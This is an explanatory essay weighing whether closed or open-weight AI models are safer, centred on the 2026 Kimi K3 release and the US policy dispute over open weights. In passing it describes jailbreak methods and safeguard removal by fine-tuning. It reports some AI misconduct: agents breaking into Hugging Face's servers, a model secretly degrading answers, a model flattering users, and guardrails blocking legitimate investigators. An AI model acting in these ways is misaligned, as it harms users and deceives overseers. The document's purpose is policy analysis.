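# Closed and open AI models: which are safer, and how company pressure affects what employees say

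## What "open" and "closed" mean, and what "safer" can mean

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very big file of numbers, usually called weights, plus some ordinary software to run it. If the company that trained the model keeps the file private and sells access over the internet, the model is closed. If the company publishes the file for anyone to download, the model is open-weight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, and Chinese companies lead among open-weight models. Closed-model companies and some safety researchers argue that keeping models closed protects the public from people who would use a powerful model to do harm, while critics reply that it mostly protects the companies' revenue.

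The argument intensified on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to publish all of them by 27 July. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company conceded that K3 still trailed the strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was small. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, collected independent rankings that put K3 third on one general index, second on another and first at coding the visible part of websites. Axios, in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), cautioned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 handles real work. A week after the launch, the British and American government institutes that test AI models found K3's cyber abilities well below those of other frontier models (the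 most capable of the day), according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

US officials had considered acting against Chinese open-weight models before K3. Axios's *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described four proposals from 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access to their models without a licence. Security agencies considered a public warning. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, and Commerce circulated draft rules under its supply-chain powers. Colleagues who disliked regulation blocked all four, but K3 revived the idea. The new options included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese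 developers, according to a New York Times account cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The White House also accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, in this case Fable. Moonshot attributed the gains to its own changes to K3's architecture, according to The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

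More than 70 companies signed a letter asking Washington not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive published a reply. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". By early August the administration had backed off. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration's August framework for cooperation before a model's release explicitly placed no restrictions on open models after their release. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, Washington had put nobody on the Entity List over the affair.

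The parties to this dispute had different concerns. Some officials feared theft of American technology and hidden flaws in Chinese models. The companies behind the letter wanted better tools for cyber defence, and Sacks objected to a duopoly. Publishing a model's weights can help with one of these concerns and make another worse, so it matters what a company releases and what kind of safety is at stake.

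### Weights and fine-tuning

To train a model, a developer shows it enormous amounts of text and adjusts its weights step by step until the outputs improve. The weights then hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Learning the weights is the expensive part. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Anyone who obtains the finished weights has the trained model without paying to develop it.

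Anyone who holds a model's weights can also change them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, usually on far fewer examples and at far lower cost than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and someone else might fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing requests for malware.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", though newspapers and companies often use them interchangeably. Open-source software comes with its code and a licence to use, change and share it freely. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, so outsiders can run and modify the model but could not rebuild it. Some attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but this gives limited protection. Özcan and colleagues recount that Meta's licence prohibited military use of its Llama models, and Chinese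 military users allegedly adopted them anyway.

### The range of release

There are several levels of openness between a model that never leaves the laboratory and one released with its data and code. The table somewhat simplifies the scale that Bengio and colleagues use and adds release to selected partners.

| Release | Who can run it | Who can alter it | Who can inspect it | Who can monitor its use | Who can withdraw it |
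|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only (Google's Flamingo) | The developer's staff | The developer | The developer and anyone it invites | The developer | The developer |
| Selected partners (Anthropic's Mythos) | Staff and chosen partners | The developer | The developer; partners can test behaviour | The developer | The developer, partner by partner |
| Public service (Claude 4) | Any customer the developer accepts | The developer | The developer; customers can test behaviour | The developer | The developer, for one customer or for all |
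| Service with fine-tuning (GPT-5) | Any customer the developer accepts | The developer, and customers within its limits | The developer; customers can test behaviour | The developer | The developer, for one customer or for all |
| Downloadable weights (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K3) | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone, except for the training data | Each operator, for its own copy only | Nobody, once copies circulate |
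| Weights, data and code (BLOOM) | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone, including by retraining | Anyone | Each operator, for its own copy only | Nobody, once copies circulate |

A developer loses much of its control over a model when it publishes the weights. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that before publication, the developer can update its filters, revoke a customer's access, watch for suspicious patterns of use or shut the model down. Afterwards it can do none of this to other people's copies. Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers. It does little to stop someone determined, because other people will have stored the file or posted it elsewhere.

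In practice the line between open and closed is a bit less sharp than the table makes it look. K3 is so large that Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators, specialised chips for AI calculations. Few people own that much hardware, so most users will go through a company that hosts K3. The host can filter requests, keep logs and ban customers, much as Anthropic does with Claude. But a banned customer can move to a host with looser rules or rent the chips, and no one has an overview of all the hosts and private copies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

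A closed model can also become open against its owner's will. Thieves who copied the weights from a company's servers could remove the safeguards from one of the most capable models in existence, and they would have no reputation to lose. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-equipped attackers. So "closed" describes a company's intention to keep the weights private, not how well it secures them.

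### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Developers protect their models against misuse in several ways, and the ways differ in whether they survive a download.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, such as a request to explain how to make a nerve agent. The developer does this by fine-tuning the model on examples and human ratings. The refusals are stored in the weights, so a downloaded copy includes them, but whoever downloads it can fine-tune them away. A developer can also keep dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, out of the original training data. Downloaded copies keep this protection too, and it is harder to undo because the model never learned from that material.

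Filters are separate programs that check a request before the model answers it, or an answer before the user sees it, and block what they classify as dangerous. They run on the server, outside the weights, so someone who runs a private copy can leave them out.

Monitoring means looking for misuse across many conversations. A user who asks one day how to reach a car's ignition switch and another day which wires connect to it may get past a filter both times. Only a record of both questions shows what the user is trying to do. The operator needs logs for this, so monitoring works only where the operator wants it.

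An operator can ban the account of a user it catches misusing its model, but a ban doesn't stop anyone from running a copy on their own machine. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts after it found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. People have done this by writing the request in Morse code, asking in a language that is rare in the training data, or splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. Jailbreaks work on both closed and open-weight models, and Bengio and colleagues mention one project that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The operator of a closed service can roll out a fix to every user at once, but when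 the publisher of an open-weight model releases a corrected version, nobody has to install it.

### Four meanings of "safer"

"Safer" most often means less misuse by outsiders, with fewer criminals, terrorists or hostile states getting useful help from the model. Nearly all the safeguards above are meant to reduce this misuse.

A model can also cause harm that nobody asked for, and "safer" then means fewer accidents. Moonshot warns buyers that K3 may "make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when it runs into a small problem or an unclear instruction. An agent (a model that acts through software tools, with little supervision) can do real damage this way, even inside the developer's laboratory before release.

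"Safer" can also mean less exposed to theft and uncontrolled spread. This risk overlaps with misuse, but it is a separate concern because the spread is irreversible. A company can fix a bad filter, but it cannot recall a model's weights once others have copied them. Publishing the weights removes the risk of theft only because anyone can then download them.

Some people use "safer" in a fourth sense, to mean that power is less concentrated. If only two or three companies have models of a certain strength, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price, and a government that pressures those companies has a say too. This concern plays a large part in the dispute, though "safety" may not be the right name for it. Zhang counts the decentralisation of power among the benefits of open weights.

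K3 does well on some of these and badly on others. It does about as badly as a model can on spread, because no one can ever withdraw it. It does better than Claude Fable 5 on concentration of power, because no single company can cut a ministry or a university off from it. Misuse is harder to score. No one controls who uses K3, but it is also less useful to a hacker than its closed rivals, if the British and American institutes measured correctly. Whether the weights are public tells us little about accidents. The tendency that Moonshot describes comes from K3's training on long, difficult tasks, and a closed model could acquire it in the same way. Whether K3 is safer than Fable overall depends on how much each of these counts.

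### Two models, two deployments, two worlds

People also confuse different comparisons. One is between two models, say K3 and Fable 5, given the same tests. The evidence is best for this comparison, because evaluators can measure how well each model hacks or how often jailbreaks work on it. But an outsider who tests a closed model also tests the service around it. Moonshot reports that Fable 5 switched to fallback behaviour in 35% of the tasks on one coding benchmark, which may have lowered its score, and that a tenth of the tasks on another triggered GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber guard. Such scores measure what a customer can do with the model, and someone who stole the weights might be able to do more.

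One can instead compare K3 on Moonshot's own service, where Moonshot keeps logs and can ban users, with a fine-tuned copy of K3 in a rented data centre. Experiments can show how easily the safeguards can be removed and what the model does afterwards, but not how often people remove them with bad intent. The record of real incidents is also lopsided. The public learned about the suspected weapons work with Claude because Anthropic could see it, but nobody can publish the same finding about private copies of K3. Counts of reported incidents will therefore tend to make well-monitored closed models look worse than they are relative to open ones.

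How a model is deployed also matters to people responding to an attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the guardrails of closed Claude models blocked Hugging Face's investigators from reverse engineering, as if that work were itself an attack. According to CBS News, the investigators used open-weight models to help with the work.

Governments care about whether a world in which companies publish the weights of frontier models is safer than one in which they do not. Testing a single model leaves out most of what matters for that comparison: which other models people could use, how quickly an open-weight model would have caught up anyway, and what defenders would have done with the access. Researchers try to account for these factors by estimating marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible, and the capability lag of open-weight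 models, which Bengio and colleagues put at under a year in early 2026. Researchers cannot observe both worlds, so they infer their conclusions from narrower evidence and rely heavily on assumptions about how people would behave.

The restrictions that officials discussed in July would not have created the closed world either. Copies of K3 outside American reach would have remained, and Chinese developers could have kept publishing models. A rule that took effect on 19 November acts earlier in the process, by requiring licences before Chinese companies can rent large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad. One person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters, in a report that The Business Times carried, that the rule might delay K3's successor to the middle of 2027. The delay would be only a rough natural experiment in having fewer open models at the frontier,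 because closed models will keep improving in the meantime and Moonshot's rival Z.AI released a new model in November.

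## The case that closed models are safer

People who argue that closed models are safer point mainly to what a developer can still do after release. In roughly their own terms, the argument runs like this:

1. The operator of a closed service can monitor how people use the model.
2. It can ban users who misuse the model.
3. It can repair the safeguards when someone finds a way around them.
4. It can withdraw the model altogether.
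5. Once the weights are public, nobody can do any of this to other people's copies.
6. Some capabilities are so dangerous that a single misuse could be a catastrophe.

They conclude that developers should not publish the weights of models with such capabilities. Premises 1 to 5 only show that the developer of a closed model has more ways to correct a mistake. That would ordinarily be a modest advantage, since companies often release flawed software and fix it later. Premise 6 makes it matter much more, because fixing a filter after a pandemic has started helps very little. But premise 6 also narrows the conclusion, because the argument gives no reason to keep a model private if it couldn't help anyone do something terrible.

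### OpenAI's reasons for keeping GPT-3 closed

In 2019 OpenAI had a language model, GPT-2, that could write coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time. The company thought the model was useful but worried that people would use it to write phishing emails. It chose a "staged release", publishing a small version first and larger ones later so that people had time to study the effects of each. When it saw no significant misuse, it published the full weights. OpenAI (2024) gave this account in a comment to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, which had asked the public in February 2024 about the risks and benefits of open weights (NTIA, 2024).

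GPT-3 followed in 2020 and was much more capable. OpenAI offered it only as a service, and said that selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. OpenAI also said that it couldn't predict what people would do with the model, so it considered it "inherently safer" to start with a service and broaden access over time than to publish the weights and lose the ability to adjust access. Both reasons favoured the same decision, so we can't tell from the decision how much each one counted.

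OpenAI's best example came later, when it worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt hackers who worked for governments and were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyber operations. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. This is good evidence for premises 1, 2 and 5, but weaker evidence that keeping the models closed prevented much harm, because a hacker who loses an account can try another model.

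OpenAI was also cautious about premise 6 in 2024. It wrote that it could not rule out catastrophic risks from future models but was not certain that they were imminent, and its own study had found that GPT-4 added no significant risk of biological attack. It expected the capabilities of frontier models to spread widely eventually, whatever any one company decided. On this view, keeping a model closed mostly gives society time to strengthen its defences. OpenAI wanted society to do this through measures such as giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models and screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

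### The Senate hearing of 2023

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, presented premise 6 to Congress in July 2023. His prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), described a six-month study with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years if developers didn't build in safeguards. He mentioned open models only briefly, as one of three ways bad actors could get AI. They could also build their own or steal it from a company.

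Senator Richard Blumenthal raised open source near the end of the hearing (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Amodei replied that a company that runs its own model can moderate its use, alter it or revoke a user's access, but after an uncontrolled release "it's entirely out of your hands". He thought that small and medium open models were not seriously dangerous and that the risks of the open models released so far were relatively limited, but he worried about where larger releases would lead. He said there might be ways to publish weights with safeguards that are harder to remove, and that the senators should challenge the advocates of open models to find them.

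In 2023, Amodei forecast that the danger in biology would arrive around 2025 or 2026. By Anthropic's measurements, he was at least partly right. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that by mid-2025 models might already have been doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He also thought that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science degree, but no training in biology, through the whole process of making a weapon. Models that are only approaching that point fall short of his forecast, and the measurements come from a company testing its own products.

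### Support from people who don't sell models

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and first author of the *International AI Safety Report*, testified beside Amodei and agreed with him. Though he had advocated open source throughout his scientific career, Bengio told the senators that publishing a dangerous model makes it available to all bad actors, who would need neither much expertise nor huge amounts of computing power to use it. He repeated a question from his colleague Geoffrey Hinton: if nuclear bombs were software, would you allow open-source nuclear bombs? Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared publishers of such models to a company that sells enriched uranium in supermarkets. These analogies apply only if the model is that dangerous, which is hard to establish.

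Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, proposed that only licensed people and organisations have access to trained models above a critical level of competence. He didn't want a few corporations to hold all the licences, so he also proposed that a substantial share of licensed organisations have a duty to spread the benefits.

Bengio has no closed model to sell, and he is a severe critic of the companies that do. *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025) describes the private development of AI inside technology companies as a serious threat to society. Bengio also wants the laboratories to stop building ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He does have his own project to promote, the non-profit LawZero, but it doesn't depend on sales of closed models.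 LawZero is developing a different kind of AI, and Canada and Germany are funding it with 300 million Canadian dollars, according to The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*.

In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he also said that his group uses leading open models and that sharing weights has the political benefit of sharing power. But he thinks nobody can stop bad actors from using an open model with dangerous capabilities, since they can simply remove the safety code. According to Fortune (2026), he estimated in April 2026 that Chinese models were about six months behind American ones, but thought the gap did little to reduce the underlying risk. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless".

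### A decision that nobody can reverse

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, stresses irreversibility. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pointed out that developers who publish weights permanently lose the options in premises 1 to 4. AISI therefore sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" for a model with dangerous capabilities. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, many of whom work at universities, also name irreversible spread as one of the difficulties in *Open technical problems in open-weight AI model risk management*.

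A developer that starts with a closed model can publish the weights later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 after it had seen how people used the smaller versions, but it can't take them back once they are published. So if nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is, the developer has a reason to wait, even when the model will probably turn out to be harmless. This reason gets weaker as people learn more about the model, and it matters little if an equally capable model is already openly available.

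Waiting also delays the benefits of open models. AISI points out that people can run these models privately, adapt them to specific tasks and rely on them not to change, and that safety researchers need access to weights for some of their work. AISI's earlier post, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, called open models "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI". It suggested that developers could stop downloads of a harmful model to slow its spread, or release a safer replacement so that people stop using the old one sooner. Keeping the weights of high-risk models private was one strong defence among several it listed.

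### Amodei's statement of July 2026

When Anthropic refused to sign the letter in defence of open weights, some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Google and OpenAI had signed, which, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three depend on. Amodei replied in an Anthropic statement on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

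His main worry was that authoritarian governments, above all China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to impose deep repression at home. They could do this whether or not they published the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

Amodei's second concern was misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, together with models that have serious alignment problems (they pursue aims their developers didn't intend). Here he thought that open-weight models, whatever country they come from, may be riskier than closed ones. His reasons were that developers can hardly enforce safeguards on them or see what people do with them, and that nobody can withdraw them. But he thought that forbidding American businesses to use open models would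 only protect American AI companies from competition. It would do nothing about this risk, because the people who would misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He wrote that the tests should settle whether open models are riskier, rather than assumptions. His view of open weights is therefore more tentative than many accounts suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* found his statement ambiguous about what should happen to an open model that does have dangerous capabilities, and noted that the industry expects open models with dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Presumably a developer could not release a model that failed a mandatory test, which for an open model would amount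 to a ban on that one release.

### Attackers and defenders in biology

The companies behind the letter argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. Amodei doubted that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that a pathogen spreads on its own, while defenders have to detect it and then vaccinate and treat very large numbers of people. If he is right, giving both sides the same model helps the attacker more, because the attacker mainly lacks knowledge, which a model can supply, while the defender also needs factories, clinical trials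 and a way to reach everyone.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, thinks that cheaper DNA synthesis and standardised laboratory kits may have made materials less of an obstacle for attackers than they used to be. Amodei also cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

He is most worried about people who have the motive but not the skill. Someone who can make and release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill many people usually lacks the training. A model could guide the loner through the work over weeks or months.

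But successful biological attacks are extremely rare, and most people don't want to commit terrorism, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, because the attacker might get infected, can't easily choose the victims and needs a lot of patience. But he adds that the motive "only has to materialize once", which shows that the risk isn't zero but not how large it is. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* makes a rough guess that open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year in expectation (an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). It stresses how uncertain this is, but still argues that open models reduce even larger risks, such as humans losing control of AI,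 by enough to outweigh the deaths. So someone can accept premise 6 and still reject the conclusion.

The argument from biology applies only partly to hacking. Amodei expects cyberattacks to kill far fewer people than biological ones, and he has some hope that defenders can keep up if they invest enough. The case for closed models in cybersecurity therefore rests more on the time defenders gain before open models catch up.

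### What has to be true of the closed model

The argument holds only if the closed model's safeguards work. If a single misuse can be catastrophic (premise 6), so can a single successful jailbreak of a closed model, and banning the account afterwards doesn't take back the instructions. Amodei accepts that people can jailbreak any model, which is why Anthropic also runs a classifier (a filter) that blocks answers related to biological weapons. If an amateur needs weeks or months of guidance, the company would also have many chances to notice.

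The weights also have to stay secret. If thieves copy them, premise 5 applies to a closed model too, and the public may not know about the theft. Some developers have already lost control of weights this way. MIRI (2024), a research institute that works on AI risk, cites the leak of Meta's LLaMA-1 and a leak that the French company Mistral reported after someone posted a link to its weights on the forum 4chan. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that companies like his should have to meet strict security standards.

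Finally, the developer has to monitor how people use its model and act on what it finds. OpenAI did this with the government hackers, and Anthropic used what it learned from the suspected weapons work with Claude to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News. But the companies chose to make these cases public. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that nothing required companies to keep their classifiers, and that some had never installed any. Classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of answering requests for some of Anthropic's models, and he feared that competitors would remove theirs to save money. A company that did so could lose much of the safety advantage that this argument claims for closed models, even if it kept its weights secret.

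## The case that open models are as safe or safer

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, technology companies addressed an open letter to American policymakers, which NVIDIA posted as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 signatories that day included Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), the software developer Simon Willison counted 235 names on 2 August. Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 on 3 August.

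Most of the letter is about competition, prices and American leadership, but a few paragraphs make a case about safety. The signatories argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because people can breach or misuse them and they can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They say a country that relies on a handful of closed models also creates single points of failure. Attackers already use advanced AI, so in their view defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. They also argue that if anyone can examine a model, more people will find its flaws and work on safeguards.

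The signatories also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. But they think a ban is the wrong response.

Closed models can fail, but that doesn't make open ones safer. An open model is easier to misuse, and anyone can get its weights without stealing them. The letter is more convincing about undetected failures, because outsiders can examine an open model more thoroughly. But the signatories give no measurements and no example of a flaw that outsiders found this way.

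They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", without explaining whether a worrying test result would count as a demonstration. If only an actual attack counts, the protection would come too late for a model that can help someone start a pandemic. Amodei agreed with much of the letter in Anthropic's reply, and mentioned new training methods that might make open models safer. His colleague Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, has since been less tentative and said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

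### Who loses access when a company withdraws it

Raffi Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026), he questioned how much a developer gains by being able to revoke access. He wrote that revocation is part of a company's contract with its customers, not a feature of the model. It does nothing about people who use someone else's model, and "the people in Amodei's threat model were never customers". Most of the companies that publish the strongest open models are beyond the US government's reach, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models, many of which run on a laptop.

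Krikorian overstates this a bit, since the hackers OpenAI cut off and the people Anthropic banned had been using those companies' services. But the closer open models are to closed ones, the less a banned user loses. Withdrawing access to a closed model takes away a dangerous ability if no open model has it yet, but very little if K3 can do the same thing.

His argument also depends on someone else having already published a capable model. It gives Anthropic a reason to doubt that keeping Claude closed achieves much, but it would not have justified Moonshot's decision to publish K3 if K3 had been the first open model with some dangerous ability.

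The power to withdraw a model can also hurt legitimate users. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a US government order restricted foreign nationals' access to it. Anthropic responded by shutting the model off for everyone, according to the law firm Steptoe. A statement quoted by Willison (2026) said the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, which was essentially asking Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other models could do this too and that defenders did it every day. By 1 July it had clearance to release Fable again, according to Heath (2026). Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, described dependence on a foreign AI company as a single point of failure that neither British organisations nor their government can control.

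Nobody could have switched off K3 this way. Whether that is good or bad depends on why the government wanted Anthropic's model offline. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claimed, customers lost an important tool for more than two weeks and the public gained almost nothing. If it had been serious, the shutdown would have been a good example of why closed models are safer.

### Concentration of power

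Andy Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, two companies that signed the letter. Three weeks before the letter came out, he made a broader argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026). He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he understands why people want to centralise access. But he argues that centralising access lets a few private companies decide who can work with the best models and what research they may do. He thinks many of the people who run these companies are thoughtful, but that their good intentions do not amount to a system of governance.

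His example is another episode with Fable 5. Researchers noticed that the model quietly gave worse answers, or passed requests to a weaker model, when they asked for help with tasks such as training a competing AI model. The documentation didn't mention this, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, but kept it. One critic, Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, said in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* that he felt Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research. Outsiders detected this restriction without access to the weights, but they might not have noticed a subtler one.

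A government can abuse control over AI too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the insecurity of open models is currently a smaller risk than restrictions on them, which would harm innovation and liberty. It sees open models as protection against a top-down system in which the government could interfere with people's access to information or services. The Fable order makes this worry more concrete, since it alone led to the loss of a model everywhere. Cato's own example is less helpful, because it blames Claude for the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents carried out. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds the risk of regulatory capture, where a few dominant companies get rules that keep competitors out.

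The argument from liberty is a good reason to be wary of a government ban on open models. It doesn't show that a company does anything wrong by keeping its own model private, or that open models are harder to misuse. Someone who accepts it still has to decide how much extra misuse to tolerate to prevent a monopoly. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, calls concentration of power a fundamental risk of AI and thinks that only wider access and democratic control can reduce it.

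Open weights spread power only to a limited extent. A ministry that downloads K3 no longer depends on Moonshot or Beijing for that model, but it still depends on Moonshot or another developer for the next one. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. He therefore asks for a research commons rather than "openness at all costs". Public and philanthropic money would fund it, and scientists could work there on frontier models without joining one of the large companies.

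Publishing K3's weights also lets an authoritarian state's police download the model as easily as its dissidents can, and the police probably have more chips to run it on. Open weights make it harder for one company or state to keep a capability to itself, but they don't stop anyone from abusing it.

### Researchers who don't sell chips or models

Many signatories would make money from wider use of open models, but Stella Biderman has less to gain. She runs EleutherAI, a non-profit that does open research on language models. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, her statement to a Senate forum before she signed the letter, she asked for more funding for open research and warned about a trend towards secrecy and privatisation. She presented open research as a condition for American leadership in AI safety as well as in innovation.

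Ai2, a non-profit research institute, wasn't among the letter's signatories on 3 August, but it published its own statement, *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), the day the letter came out. The statement argues that people should be able to trust independent evidence about a model instead of the developer's assurances. For example, researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Ai2's Olmo 3 to show that paraphrased copies of test questions in the training data can make models look better than they are. This matters for safety because developers and governments rely on tests to decide whether a model is dangerous.

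The researchers needed Olmo 3's training data and copies of the model from different stages of training, and Moonshot released neither for K3. Ai2's argument therefore supports fully open models much more strongly than models with only open weights. Researchers quoted by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, similarly complain that without the training data, they can't study how it shapes a model's cultural assumptions. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the result of a process involving more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy experts, found that openness can improve safety through independent scrutiny and decentralised protections. But the paper's idea of openness also includes shared tools and public governance, so K3's weights alone would provide only part of it.

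These researchers are not completely disinterested either. Ai2 received a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA, according to its *Open by design* (2026), and academics need open models for their careers. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research (including mine!)" in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026). But he takes the security worries seriously. He writes that although safeguards on closed models aren't foolproof, leaving a pistol on the table is still different from locking it in a cabinet. He also sees value in having a company to hold liable when its model breaks into someone's system.

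### Why weights are not like source code

The signatories think open-source software has already shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". When someone finds a security hole in an open-source program, they can point to the lines of code that cause it. The maintainers, who look after the official version, correct those lines. Other programmers read the correction and check that it works. Users then install the update.

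People can't read weights like this. No single number among K3's trillions contains the rule that the model should refuse to help with nerve agents. To fix a bad behaviour, a developer usually trains the model further and then tests whether the behaviour is gone. The training can also break something else. Tse, Galeev and colleagues note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

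Volunteers who improve open-source software mostly contribute their time, as Artzi points out, but training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy. Volunteers can fine-tune K3, but they can't easily train a better model from scratch.

Defenders of open models can reply that people can learn from a model's weights without reading them like code. They can test how the model behaves and, with the weights, they can also record what happens inside it while it works on an answer, or change part of it and see how the answer changes. Tse and colleagues point out that some research of this kind is impossible through an ordinary paid service. People who test a model's defences can also use the same tools that real attackers would.

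I think this reply rescues a weaker version of the comparison.

Many people, including attackers, can study an open model, although they learn less from its weights than a programmer learns from code. Mazin Gilbert, who heads the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, told a conference in Lisbon that everyone can see the vulnerabilities in open models, but that this also lets people fix them, Cybernews reported.

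The comparison with open-source software is weaker when it comes to updates. Users of open-source software often install updates late, but they have a good reason to install them, because a security hole puts their own computers at risk. Whether users of an open model have a similar reason depends on the flaw. A company wants the fix if K3 makes reckless decisions on its behalf, but a criminal who uses a jailbreak to get his copy of K3 to write malware doesn't, even though his victims would. Experience with open-source software is therefore a better guide to accidents with open models than to their misuse.

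### Fixes and defenders

An open model can be as safe as a closed one only if the flaws outsiders find get fixed and the fixes reach users. Casper and colleagues describe a case where this happened with a closed model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. The evaluators didn't need the weights to find the problem, and OpenAI could fix it on its own service. It couldn't do the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

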